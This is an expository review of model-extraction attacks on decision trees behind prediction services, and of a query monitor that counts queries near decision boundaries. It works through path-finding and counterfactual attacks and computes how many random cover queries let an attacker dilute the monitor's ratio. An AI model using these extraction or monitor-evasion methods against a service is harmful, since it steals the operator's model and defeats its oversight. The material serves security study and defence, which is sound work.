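*Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021), a learning theory paper, studies a similar kind of access, in which the learner can ask whether two inputs fall in the same leaf. For a tree of size $s$ with $d$ features, it gives an algorithm whose expected number of queries grows as $ds^2$ times a logarithm that depends on the required accuracy.

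### Incomplete queries

BigML also accepted queries with missing features. When a test in the tree required a missing value, BigML stopped there and returned the prediction and score for that node. The attacker could therefore identify internal nodes as well as leaves, and could work from the top of the tree down instead of from leaf to leaf.

In the three-leaf tree, an empty query stops at the first test. Supplying only $x_2$ changes nothing, while supplying only $x_1$ moves the query further down, so the first test must use $x_1$. BigML made this step unnecessary because its response listed the features on the route, including the one missing from the query. The attacker searches along $x_1$ alone to find the cut at 6, then fixes $x_1$ at 0 and searches along $x_2$ to find the cut at 3. The whole attack takes 25 queries because it locates each cut only once.

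Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on eight trees that BigML's users had made public. They downloaded the trees but used only the information the online service would have returned. They set the precision to 0.001 and measured agreement on real data.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Complete queries | Agreement | With incomplete queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
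| Tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Happiness survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.98% | 2,752 | 100% |
| Email importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.13% | 4,081 | 99.81% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Medical charges | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 100% | 1,788 | 100% |
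| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% | 7,390 | 100% |

The attack needed between a third and four fifths fewer queries when it used incomplete queries, on every tree except the steak survey. There, the attack without incomplete queries used fewer, but only because it missed many of the leaves.

Tramèr and colleagues also carried out the attack online. They trained a tree on BigML using the German credit data, which rates the risk of loan applicants. They offered the tree for paid use from one account and copied it from another. Copying it took 1,150 incomplete queries and about ten and a half minutes, most of it spent waiting for answers. Copying a tree for the steak survey took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. At BigML's minimum prices at the time, the 1,150 queries would have cost between 12 cents and $5.75, depending on the subscription, though a model's owner could charge more. They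 reported the attacks to the affected services in February 2016.

### When two leaves share an identifier

The steak survey had only 430 respondents, so the tree's 193 leaves held just over two each on average. With so few examples per leaf, many leaves presumably had the same counts and therefore the same score, which left only 28 distinct identifiers.

Shared identifiers cause two kinds of error. If leaves A and C in the three-leaf tree had the same identifier, the search from (2, 1) along $x_1$ would find that identifier at both ends and miss the cut at 6, so the attacker would record A as covering the whole range of $x_1$. The attacker would still reach (10, 10) from leaf B, but would discard it because its identifier is already on the list. Tramèr and colleagues fix the second error by also treating an input as new if it falls outside the box recorded for its identifier. Since (10, 10)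 lies outside A's box, the attacker maps it as a separate leaf. The resulting boxes overlap, but every input gets the right answer.

The extra check can't help if the attacker never reaches a leaf. Take a tree with a single feature and three leaves, where the middle leaf covers only the values from 6 to 7 and the outer two share an identifier. Both ends of the feature's range return the same identifier, so the search stops at once. The attacker finds the middle leaf only if the random starting input falls in it. The top-down version works better here, presumably because the response includes the feature used in each test even when the identifiers don't reveal a change.

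A service can deliberately make leaves share identifiers by rounding its scores. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the top-down attack with scores rounded to fewer than five decimal places. The attacks on the tax and email-importance trees worked as well as before until scores were rounded to two decimals, but for other classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Rounding the scores did not hinder the attack on the two regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class, because their predictions already differed from leaf to leaf. Rounding the predictions as well would make the service less useful.

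### If the service returns only labels

Without scores, all leaves with the same label share an identifier, so a two-class tree has only two identifiers. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this case. They also doubted that a surrogate tree would work well, because the usual training algorithms are greedy and choose each test by what looks best at that point.

In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) later ran the path-finding attack without scores or incomplete queries. On eight classification trees, its best agreement ranged from 54%, on a two-class diabetes tree with 126 leaves, to 95%, on a nine-leaf tree that sorts irises into three species. The 54% is barely better than random guessing. The attack used only 193 queries on the diabetes tree, which suggests that it kept finding matching ends and had nowhere left to search. The attack still fully recovered a regression tree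 with 158 leaves, using 28,088 queries.

Their own attack recovered all ten of their test trees perfectly by using a hardware side channel that reveals whether the processor goes left or right at each node. A query monitor can't detect this. *BarkBeetle* (2025) describes a related attack that causes hardware faults while the tree is running.

Part of the difficulty with labels is unavoidable. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who has a fixed set of $n$ inputs and must determine the label of each. If every leaf has its own label and the number of leaves is fixed, the learner needs on the order of $d + \log n$ queries. With only two labels, some trees require a number of queries proportional to $n$. In the single-feature tree above, if the outer leaves are both labelled "refuse" and the narrow middle leaf is labelled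 "grant", a "refuse" answer gives no hint of where the "grant" leaf is, so the learner may have to try nearly every input. If all three labels differ, a line search between the outer leaves finds the middle one.

Real trees may be easier than this. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can approximate a two-class tree with few labels if no route tests the same feature twice and the inputs form a regular grid, but that the number of labels rises sharply without these assumptions. For trees with only yes/no features, Tramèr and colleagues compare their attack with an older label-only algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour. The number of queries the older algorithm needs grows with $2^{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the depth of the tree, while path-finding needs only on the order of $m \cdot d$ queries.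 In a tree shaped like a long chain, the depth is almost equal to the number of leaves, so path-finding, which uses leaf identifiers, needs exponentially fewer queries.

### Exact copies from counterfactual answers

If a service withholds scores but explains its decisions, the explanations can also help an attacker copy its model. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses counterfactual explanations to copy decision trees exactly. Its Tree Reconstruction Attack doesn't need leaf identifiers. It assumes that, for a given input, the attacker can specify a box and obtain the closest input inside it with a different label, or learn that none exists.

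The attacker starts with the whole input space as one box and queries its centre. If the service returns a counterfactual, the attacker cuts the box at the new values of the features that changed, then repeats the process on each smaller box. If no counterfactual exists, every input in the box must have the same label as the centre, so the attacker is finished with that box.

Suppose the three leaves of the worked tree have three different labels. The centre of the square, (5, 5), lies in B. The nearest input with another label is just past $x_1 = 6$, so the attacker cuts there. The right-hand box, centred at (8, 5), contains no counterfactual, so it is leaf C. The centre of the left-hand box, (3, 5), has a counterfactual at $x_2 = 3$, so the attacker cuts there and confirms the last two boxes with one query each. This takes five queries, compared with 38 for path-finding, because a counterfactual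 gives the exact position of a cut without any halving.

The copy is functionally equivalent to the target because the attacker labels a box only after learning that it contains no other label. The attacker will find even a narrow "grant" leaf between two "refuse" leaves, because the service will return a counterfactual from it. This guarantee depends on the service always finding the closest counterfactual. If its method can miss one, the lack of a counterfactual doesn't prove that the box has a single label. Many services would presumably refuse to search inside an arbitrary box, although a lender might let applicants state which changes are possible for them.

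### How far from the best possible attack

The attacker was lucky to find the cut at $x_1 = 6$ first. If the cut on $x_2$ had been at 4.5 instead of 3, it would have been closer to (5, 5), and the attacker would have found it first. Cutting the whole square there would have split leaf C in two. The attacker would then have had to find the cut at $x_1 = 6$ once in each half and confirm four boxes instead of three, for a total of seven queries.

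Khouna and colleagues measure this waste with a competitive ratio, a concept from the study of algorithms that must act before they have all the information. The ratio compares the attack, in the worst case, with an all-knowing attacker who already has the tree and only needs enough queries to prove that it is correct. A tree with $n$ cuts requires at least $2n+1$ queries even then. If feature $j$ has $s_j$ of the cuts, their formula for the ratio simplifies to

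$$\frac{2\prod_{j=1}^{d}(s_j+1)-1}{2n+1}.$$

The product counts the cells of the grid formed when every cut runs across the whole space. In the worst case, the attacker has to confirm each cell separately and make one fewer cut than there are cells. The ratio is 7/5 for one cut on each of two features, as in the example. For 20 cuts, it is about 5.9 when they are spread evenly over two features and about 2,880 when they are spread over ten.

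Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that divides the space this way can achieve a better ratio, even by querying somewhere other than the centre, because an adversary could always place the cuts so that the attacker first finds the one that belongs at the bottom of the tree. The proof doesn't cover attacks that work differently, and no adversary arranges the cuts in trees trained on real data.

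Some trees are so large that stealing them takes many queries, however well the attacker chooses them. If a tree divides two features into a chessboard and every square can have its own label, any attacker must query each square at least once, because nothing else reveals its label. Ten cuts on each feature make 121 squares, so even the all-knowing attacker needs at least 121 queries.

### Measured query counts

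Khouna and colleagues trained trees on public data on subjects such as income, credit and school performance, with depth limits from 4 to 10 or no limit. Their attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding to copy a tree exactly. The gap was smaller for large trees on the data sets with the most features, which is consistent with how the attack's worst-case number of queries grows. The comparison somewhat favors the newer attack, because each counterfactual it receives contains far more information than the label and score that path-finding receives.

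The attack also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that such combinations would be harder to steal, and path-finding can't handle them because a combined vote doesn't identify a leaf in any one tree. But a forest's answers still change only at cuts on single features, so its input space also divides into boxes. Khouna and colleagues copied forests trained on COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants, with remarkably few queries:

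| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Average queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 73.6 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 138.8 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 147.6 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95.2 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 129.6 |

Surrogates trained on counterfactuals from 3,000 queries reached 98% to 100% agreement on the same forests, but without proof that they were exact. Khouna and colleagues explain the low query counts by saying that the trees in a large forest repeat one another, so a much smaller tree can represent the whole forest. The data probably helped too, because COMPAS has only five features in these experiments, three of them yes/no, which leaves few places for a tree to split. These forest results are therefore weak evidence about targets with dozens of continuous features.

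The Tree Reconstruction Attack also leaves less evidence than path-finding because it queries the centres of boxes. In the three-leaf tree, all five of its queries are at least 1 away from any edge.

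## A monitor that counts queries close to the boundary

Nearly half of the path-finding attack's queries on the three-leaf tree were close to a decision boundary. A service can use its own tree to measure this share for each customer and react when it gets too high. Quiring, Arp and Rieck built such a monitor for decision trees in *Fraternal Twins* (2017), the preprint of *Forgotten Siblings*. They took the idea from digital watermarking, where researchers had been dealing with the same kind of attack for about twenty years.

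### Where the idea comes from

A simple watermarking scheme adds a secret random pattern $v$ to an image, pixel by pixel. To check whether an image $x$ contains the pattern, the detector multiplies each pixel by the matching value of $v$, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold $\eta$:

$$x \cdot v > \eta .$$

The sum tends to be larger when the image contains the pattern, because the sum then includes the pattern multiplied by itself. This detector is a linear classifier with weights $v$ and constant $-\eta$, and its classes are "marked" and "unmarked".

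Someone who wants to remove a watermark can often run the detector on any image, for example through a media player that won't play marked copies. Watermarking researchers call using the detector this way an oracle attack. *SurFree* (2020), a paper on fooling image classifiers, traces such attacks back to 1997 and notes that they already used binary search to reach the boundary. One well-known version, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, starts from an image on the boundary and changes one pixel slightly. It then uses a line search to get back to the boundary and records how much closer to or further from the original image the new point is. After doing this for every pixel, the attacker knows which way to change the image to hide the watermark with less damage. If the boundary is flat, one round is enough.

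One round on an image of 128 by 128 pixels takes 16,384 line searches, so a limit on the number of queries can be a strong defence. In the opening stage of Break Our Watermarking System, a public contest, participants could call the detector only 30 times a day. At about ten calls per line search, one round would take 15 years. The organisers dropped the limit in the next stage, and few prediction services could impose it on paying customers.

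Designers of watermarks also tried to make the boundary harder to find. They randomised the answers near it, replaced a flat boundary with a fractal, or added small indents, known as snake traps, to stop attackers who wander along it at random. *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (Quiring, 2021) describes how attackers got around several of these defences. They followed the smoother envelope of a fractal boundary. To deal with random answers, they could use an attack by Kalker, which queries a circle of points around a boundary point and averages the results. Most of the circle lies outside the random region, so the noise hardly affects the average. According to Quiring, researchers moved on to defences that keep track of past queries because the earlier ones made attacks harder but didn't prevent them.

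Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2014), in *Are you threatening me?*, proposed two ways to detect an attack on a watermark detector. One makes minimal assumptions about the attacker's behavior, while the other assumes that the attack follows a well-defined path. They reported that a few observations were enough in either case. Quiring and colleagues credit this work with two tests that a service could run on its query log. One counts queries close to the boundary, and the other looks for traces of a line search.

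Counting close queries works against any attack that has to operate near the boundary, whatever pattern its queries form, but the service must decide how close is too close. A test for line searches doesn't need this threshold. It can use principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of points varies most. If nearly all the variation among recent queries is in one direction, the queries lie on a line. The test would miss an attacker who approaches the boundary in some other way. Quiring and colleagues suggested adding a line-search test to their monitor but didn't try it.

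In a 2015 follow-up, Tondi and the same co-authors extended the counting test to traffic that mixes honest queries with an attacker's, which is more realistic than a log from only one or the other. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues then studied an attacker who knows about the countermeasures and adapts to them, and what happens when both sides play as well as they can (*Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, 2017).

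### A second function beside the classifier

Quiring and colleagues write all these defences in one general form. Let $f$ be the classifier and $x_t$ the current query. A service with a monitor returns

$$f_m(x_t) = \psi\big(f(x_t),\; m(x_t, x_{t-1}, \dots, x_{t-l})\big).$$

Here $m$ is the monitor, which reads the current query and the $l$ queries before it, and $\psi$ either passes on the true answer $f(x_t)$ or triggers the reaction.

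The defence doesn't change the classifier, so every answer is exact until the monitor raises an alarm, unlike when noise is added near the boundary. The defence also carries over easily from watermarking, because $m$ and $\psi$ in the formula stay the same when a classifier replaces the watermark detector.

The monitor only works if the service runs on the operator's machines, because an attacker who has the classifier on their own device could erase its memory after every query. The operator must also be able to read the queries, which can conflict with customers' privacy. *VOW* (2026) describes a service that detects watermarks in text written by language models without learning what the text is, and acknowledges that hiding the queries also prevents the service from noticing that they are related. A classifier that accepts encrypted inputs would presumably have the same problem.

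### Setting the security margin

The monitor needs to know what counts as close. A fixed distance wouldn't work well for a tree, because its features can have different units, and because honest inputs crowd around some edges and avoid others. Quiring and colleagues therefore derive the distance from the training data. The result is the security margin, a strip along the inside of each leaf's edges where honest inputs should be rare. It has nothing to do with the margin that an SVM maximises in training. They construct it as follows:

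1. Choose a leaf and select the training examples that fall inside it.
2. For each feature, estimate how the values of these examples are distributed.
3. Find the value at which this density falls below a chosen limit on the way to the edge. The strip between that value and the edge is the margin for that feature.
4. Repeat this for every leaf.

Step 2 uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each example and adds the bumps up. With $n$ examples at values $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the estimated density at $z$ is

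$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G\!\left(\frac{z - z_i}{h}\right),$$

where $G$ is the shape of the bump, such as a bell curve, and $h$ sets its width. This requires no prior assumption about the shape of the distribution.

In the three-leaf tree, leaf A lies below the cut at $x_1 = 6$ and leaf C above it. Suppose A contains five training examples, with $x_1$ values of 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, and C contains four, at 7, 8, 8.5 and 9. With bell curves of width 0.5 and a density limit of 0.05, A's margin runs from about 4.76 to 6, and C's from 6 to about 6.17. A's margin is about seven times as wide as C's because C's examples come much closer to the cut. Under these estimates, about 1.3% of honest inputs to A and 0.6% of those to C would fall inside the margins.

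The density limit lets the service control how often honest queries land in the margin. But a leaf can have several edges, and a query counts if it is close to any of them. If a leaf had five edges and each had 5% of the leaf's honest queries close to it, independently of the others, 23% of those queries would be in the margin. So the limit for a single edge has to be much stricter than the rate the service will accept overall.

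The estimate also depends on the training examples in the leaf. In the two largest trees in the experiment, each leaf contained about nine on average. With so few, the position of the margin depends heavily on the outermost example and on the width of the bumps. If examples lie almost on the edge, the density may never fall below the limit. The rule as stated would then leave no margin on that side, so the monitor would not count the queries of a line search there.

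### From counts to an alarm

For each leaf, the monitor counts how many queries have landed in it and how many of those were inside the margin. Checking a query only means comparing its features with the stored limits for one leaf, and a tree with 89 leaves needs just 178 counters. If leaf $j$ has received $n_j$ queries, $s_j$ of them in the margin, the margin ratio for a tree with $L$ leaves is

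$$\varphi = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{s_j}{n_j}.$$

The monitor reports an attack when $\varphi$ exceeds the threshold $\tau = 0.3$, which Quiring and colleagues obtained by cross-validation before the main experiment.

The formula above follows the preprint. The published version instead describes the ratio of queries inside the margin to queries outside it, and Quiring kept that wording in 2021. With three queries inside and seven outside, the preprint's ratio is 0.3 and the published one is 0.43. A threshold of 0.3 on the published ratio would be reached when only 23% of a leaf's queries were in the margin. Both versions report identical results, so the change may just be loose wording.

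The monitor would catch the attack on the three-leaf tree almost immediately. The table below applies the margins from the example to the attacker's opening search along $x_1$, with $x_2$ held at 1, a value assumed to be outside any margin. Leaf B, which has received no queries, counts as zero.

| Query | $x_1$ sent | Leaf | In the margin? | A: in margin / all | C: in margin / all | $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
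| 1 | 2 | A | no | 0/1 | none yet | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | A | no | 0/2 | none yet | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | C | no | 0/2 | 0/1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | A | yes | 1/3 | 0/1 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 7.5 | C | no | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 6.25 | C | no | 1/3 | 0/3 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 5.625 | A | yes | 2/4 | 0/3 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 5.938 | A | yes | 3/5 | 0/3 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 6.094 | C | yes | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 6.016 | C | yes | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.33 |

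The alarm goes off at the tenth query, when the attacker knows only that the cut lies between 5.938 and 6.016 and hasn't finished mapping any leaf.

In a larger tree the ratio rises more slowly, because each leaf contributes at most $1/L$ to it. If leaves without queries count as zero, an attacker must reach at least 27 leaves of an 89-leaf tree before $\varphi$ can exceed 0.3. Averaging only over the leaves that have received queries would raise the alarm sooner, but the ratio would also fluctuate more at the start. Even in the three-leaf tree, a single honest query that falls in a margin sets that leaf's share to 1 and $\varphi$ to 0.33. A real service would need to wait for a minimum number of queries before acting on the ratio.

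Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing, count monitors among the most prominent defences, but point out that detection only informs the owner that someone is trying to steal the model. To protect the model, the service must also react. Quiring and colleagues tested two reactions, in which the service either blocks all further access or starts to answer at random.

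Random answers are particularly damaging to path-finding. Normally, the attacker keeps halving only the intervals that contain a real cut, because only those have different identifiers at their ends. If the service instead picks each answer at random from $k$ identifiers, on average $2 - 2/k$ of the two new halves have different identifiers at their ends. With five identifiers, that is 1.6 halves, so ten rounds of halving leave about 110 intervals to search instead of one. Many of these also seem to contain new leaves, which the attacker adds to the queue. With only two identifiers, the midpoint always matches one of the ends, so the number of intervals doesn't grow. This growth therefore depends on random confidence scores as well as random labels, at least for trees with two classes.

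An attacker could detect the random answers by sending the same query twice. They would then know that the alarm had gone off and could keep whatever they had extracted before it. An honest customer who sets off the alarm by accident would notice being blocked, but might go on using random answers without ever noticing.

### The experiment without cover queries

Quiring and colleagues tested the monitor on five public data sets with between 150 and 1,599 samples. They used half of each data set to train a tree and set its margins, and kept the other half to imitate an honest user. They then attacked the tree with the path-finding code that Tramèr and colleagues had published, and repeated the whole procedure five times. The figures below are for an attacker who does not try to hide. The last column is the extracted fraction $p$, the share of leaves the attacker had recovered when the monitor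 blocked the attack.

| Data set | Samples | Features | Leaves (average) | Queries for the whole tree, no monitor | Queries until blocked | Extracted fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 0.09 |
| Carseats | 400 | 8 | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 0.20 |
| College | 777 | 17 | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 0.10 |
| Orange Juice | 1,070 | 11 | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 0.20 |
| Wine Quality | 1,599 | 11 | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 0.11 |

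The attacker recovered every leaf of every tree without a monitor, but never more than a fifth of the leaves with one. On the iris data, the extracted fraction amounts to less than half a leaf on average, so the monitor must have stopped some attacks before they recovered any leaves. The extracted fractions were the same when the service answered at random instead of blocking, because either response kept the attacker from learning anything useful after the alarm. The attacks that received random answers were still running when Quiring and colleagues stopped them at one million queries. The honest sequences ended with a margin ratio of 0.2 or less on all five data sets, so none would have triggered the alarm.

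These results show that the monitor recognises an undisguised path-finding attack. Whether it does so "at the very beginning", as Quiring and colleagues put it, is less certain. On the orange juice data, the attacker had sent 846 queries and mapped about twelve leaves before the monitor detected the attack. The extracted fraction also doesn't show how useful the partial copy was, because some leaves receive far more inputs than others. Twelve leaves out of 59 could cover most of the inputs that matter to the attacker, or almost none. Measuring how often the partial copy and the target agree on real data would have shown how useful the copy was.

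### How strong the evidence is

The simulated honest users were a nearly ideal case for the monitor. Their queries came from the same data set as the examples that determined the margins, so they tended to fall outside the margins, as the training examples did. If a lender opened a branch in a poorer region, its applications would have a different distribution, and more of them might fall where training examples were rare, which the monitor couldn't distinguish from an attack.

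The comparison between honest users and attackers was also uneven. The monitor checked the ratio throughout the attack and acted as soon as it exceeded 0.3, while honest users' ratios were reported only after the complete sequence. A ratio can pass 0.3 early and then settle below 0.2. This is most likely in small trees, where each leaf accounts for a large share of the ratio. In a five-leaf tree, two honest queries that land in the margins of two different leaves at the start give a ratio of 0.4. A fair test would report the highest ratio each honest user reached.

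Five data sets with five repetitions each give at most 25 honest sequences. Even if these were independent, seeing no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. They weren't fully independent, because the repetitions reshuffled the same samples. A false alarm rate near that would be unacceptable for a service with thousands of customers. The cross-validation that produced the threshold may also have used the same data, which would make the gap between 0.2 and 0.3 look more reliable than it is.

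The trees were also small. The largest average here was 89.4 leaves, while six of the eight BigML trees that Tramèr and colleagues had copied had more than 100. It isn't obvious which way size would affect the result. A larger tree has fewer training examples for each margin, unless the data set grows too, but the attacker also has more edges to find and so sends more queries near them.

Services may also accept kinds of query that the monitor wasn't designed for. Quiring and colleagues suggest that BigML could easily deploy the monitor, but it would need an extra rule for BigML's incomplete queries. The monitor counts queries by leaf, and an incomplete query can stop before it reaches one. Without the extra rule, an attacker could use the top-down version of path-finding. The monitor would also miss the counterfactual attack by Khouna and colleagues, which never searches for edges.

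### SVMs and later work

In the published paper, but not in the preprint, Quiring and colleagues write that the defence also applies to models such as SVMs, where an attacker looks for the boundary through queries. They ran no experiment on an SVM. Quiring repeated the claim in 2021, again without a test.

There is a good argument for using this monitor with a linear SVM, which has the same kind of boundary as the simple watermark detector for which the method was invented. The attacks on a linear SVM also put most of their queries close to that boundary. The service could count the queries for which the weighted sum $g(x)$ has a small absolute value. This would also work for a curved boundary, since a kernel SVM computes such a sum, though a small value doesn't always mean that the query is close to the boundary.

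Other parts of the design are harder to apply to an SVM. An SVM has no leaves, so the monitor would have a single overall ratio, or perhaps one for each class, instead of an average over many regions. Honest queries may also be more of a problem, because when the classes overlap, a large part of the training data can be support vectors, which are the examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Many honest queries would then fall close to the boundary too, so the service would have to make the security margin very narrow and would notice a line search only in its last few steps.

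Quiring and colleagues released their code and data, so others could have checked the results or tried the monitor on SVMs. A search found no later replications of this monitor and no published attacks on it. The chapter on the monitor in Quiring's thesis reports the same figures as the 2018 paper.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an existing monitor, Boundary Detection, that uses a similar idea to catch people trying to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. It counts a query as close to the boundary if the classifier gives its two most likely classes almost the same probability, and flags accounts that send many such queries. It doesn't need margins constructed from training data, and it works for any classifier that computes probabilities. The path-finding attack would be harder to catch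 this way, because a tree's probabilities stay the same right up to the edge of a leaf.

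## Cover queries from an attacker without training data

The monitor raises an alarm based on the share of queries that fall in the margin, which an attacker can lower by sending cover queries meant to fall outside it. Whether this prevents an alarm depends on how many cover queries the attacker sends and how many of them land in the margin by accident.

### How many cover queries one leaf needs

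Take a leaf that receives $n$ attack queries, a share $a$ of them in the margin. For each attack query the attacker adds $k$ cover queries, and a share $c$ of these also falls in the margin. The leaf has then received $n + kn$ queries, of which $an + ckn$ were in the margin, so its ratio is

$$\varphi = \frac{an + ckn}{n + kn} = \frac{a + kc}{1 + k}.$$

To keep this below the threshold $\tau$, the attacker needs $a + kc < \tau(1 + k)$, or $k(\tau - c) > a - \tau$. If $c$ is smaller than $\tau$, dividing by $\tau - c$ gives

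$$k > \frac{a - \tau}{\tau - c}.$$

Suppose 80% of the attack queries and 10% of the cover queries fall in the margin, and the threshold is 0.3. To avoid the alarm, the number of cover queries per attack query, $k$, must exceed $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. With two cover queries per attack query, the ratio is 0.33, which sets off the alarm. With three, it is 0.275, and the attacker sends four queries for each answer it uses. Under the published wording of the ratio, the alarm goes off when 23% of all queries fall in the margin, so $k$ must exceed about 4.4.

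When $c$ is equal to $\tau$ or larger, no number of cover queries is enough. The ratio is a weighted average of $a$ and $c$, so more cover moves it towards $c$ but never past it. Just below that limit, the price rises steeply:

| Share of cover queries in the margin ($c$) | Cover queries per attack query must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.29 | 50 |
| 0.30 or more | no number is enough |

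An attacker who sends ten cover queries per attack query can tolerate up to 25% of them landing in the margin. Sending forty raises this limit only to 28.75%, so improving the cover queries soon helps more than adding to them. The same tactic works against monitors that don't measure distance from the boundary. Diluting the traffic to get past *FDINet* (2023), a monitor for neural networks, raised the number of queries by 252% to 581%.

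### Where a random input lands

Quiring and colleagues name two obstacles to doing this to a decision tree. An attacker who doesn't know how the training data are distributed can't tell where the margins lie, and must also lower the ratio in almost every leaf. The researchers therefore gave their attacker the simplest kind of cover, an input with each feature's value drawn at random from its range.

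Uniformly random inputs fall in the margin far more often than honest ones, because a strip with few training examples can still be wide. In the three-leaf tree, leaf A's margin along $x_1$ catches only about 1.3% of honest inputs, but it spans 21% of the leaf's width and so catches 21% of random inputs. Leaf C's narrower margin catches about 4% of random inputs.

Leaf A has a second edge, at $x_2 = 3$. If the margin there took up the same proportion of the leaf, a random input would land in at least one of the two margins 37% of the time. That is above the threshold of 0.3, so random cover queries could never bring this leaf's ratio down far enough. Honest inputs, at 1.3% per edge, would still fall in a margin less than 3% of the time.

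More features can make this worse. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each feature puts a random input in the margin with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, and that one such feature is enough. With $d$ features,

$$c = 1 - 0.95^d .$$

This is about 19% for 4 features, the number in the iris data, and about 58% for 17, the number in the College data. It passes 30% at seven features. With 4 features, five cover queries per attack query would hide an attack with $a = 0.8$, but with 17, no number of cover queries would hide it.

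The illustration probably exaggerates the effect for small trees. A leaf has edges only along the features tested on the path to it. In a balanced tree with 19 leaves, about the average for College, each path has four or five tests. At most five features would then contribute, and $c$ would be about 23% instead of 58%.

### Leaves that random inputs rarely reach

A cover query dilutes only the leaf it lands in, even if it is far from every edge. In a tree with 89 leaves, sending the same cover query a million times would lower $\varphi$ by at most 1/89, or about 0.011.

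"Almost every leaf" slightly overstates the requirement, because $\varphi$ is an average and low ratios in some leaves can offset high ratios in others. Suppose leaves without cover have a ratio of 0.8 and well-covered leaves have a ratio of 0.1. The average then stays below 0.3 as long as fewer than two sevenths of the leaves lack cover. The attacker therefore has to cover a little over 71% of the leaves, or more if the cover in each is thin.

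Random inputs reach each leaf in proportion to its share of the input space, and leaves can differ enormously in size. The $k$ in the formula is the number of cover queries per attack query within a single leaf. If a leaf occupies a share $v$ of the input space and receives a share $r$ of the attack queries, an attacker who sends 40 random cover queries per attack query overall sends $40v/r$ per attack query in that leaf.

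Suppose the attacker divides the attack queries evenly among 89 leaves. A leaf that fills 0.1% of the space then gets about 3.6 cover queries per attack query, which is enough if $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.1$. A leaf that fills 0.01% gets about 0.36, and its ratio falls only from 0.8 to 0.62. Leaves can easily be about this small, since a leaf limited to a fifth of the range on each of five features fills about 0.03% of the space.

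An attacker can reach small leaves by sending more random queries, since some will eventually land in them. Sending more doesn't help in a leaf where 30% or more of random inputs fall in the margin.

### The test with 40 cover queries per attack query

Quiring and colleagues ran the disguised attack on the same five data sets, against a service that blocks an account when the alarm goes off. They sent 40 random cover queries for every path-finding query, so attack queries made up 2.4% of the traffic. Quiring later explained that the number 40 was meant to show the effect of a substantial increase in queries. For comparison, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor for language-model services on batches with as little as 5% attack queries.

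Dividing the total number of queries by 41 gives the approximate number of attack queries among them:

| Data set | Features | All queries, with cover | Attack queries among them | Attack queries until blocked, without cover | Extracted fraction with cover | Extracted fraction without cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 4,412 | 108 | 38 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Carseats | 8 | 15,156 | 370 | 148 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
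| College | 17 | 8,974 | 219 | 244 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Orange Juice | 11 | 86,354 | 2,106 | 846 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Wine Quality | 11 | 37,406 | 912 | 978 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

On the iris data, the cover queries disguised the attack completely, and the attacker made all 108 attack queries that path-finding needs to recover the whole tree when there is no monitor. On Carseats and Orange Juice, the attacker made about two and a half times as many attack queries as without cover and recovered nearly half of the leaves.

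On College and Wine Quality, the attacker sent roughly 8,750 and 36,500 cover queries respectively, with no benefit. The monitor blocked the attacker after slightly fewer attack queries than without cover, and the attacker recovered no more of the tree. Cover queries may have caused the earlier block by landing in the margins of leaves that the attack had not yet reached, which would have raised the average. The difference could also be chance, because each figure combines only five runs and the paper doesn't report how much they varied.

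Quiring and colleagues summarise the test by saying that the attacker still can't extract the whole tree and recovers only half of the leaves. This summary fits two of the five data sets, is wrong for iris, and understates how well the monitor did on College and Wine Quality. In a caption in the preprint, they limit the claim about full reconstruction to the larger data sets.

The extracted fraction broadly falls as the number of features rises, as the illustration suggests. But the number of features alone does not explain the results, because Orange Juice and Wine Quality both have 11, and the attacker recovered more than four times as large a fraction of the Orange Juice trees. The number of leaves does not explain them either, since College has fewer than 19 on average and Orange Juice has 59.

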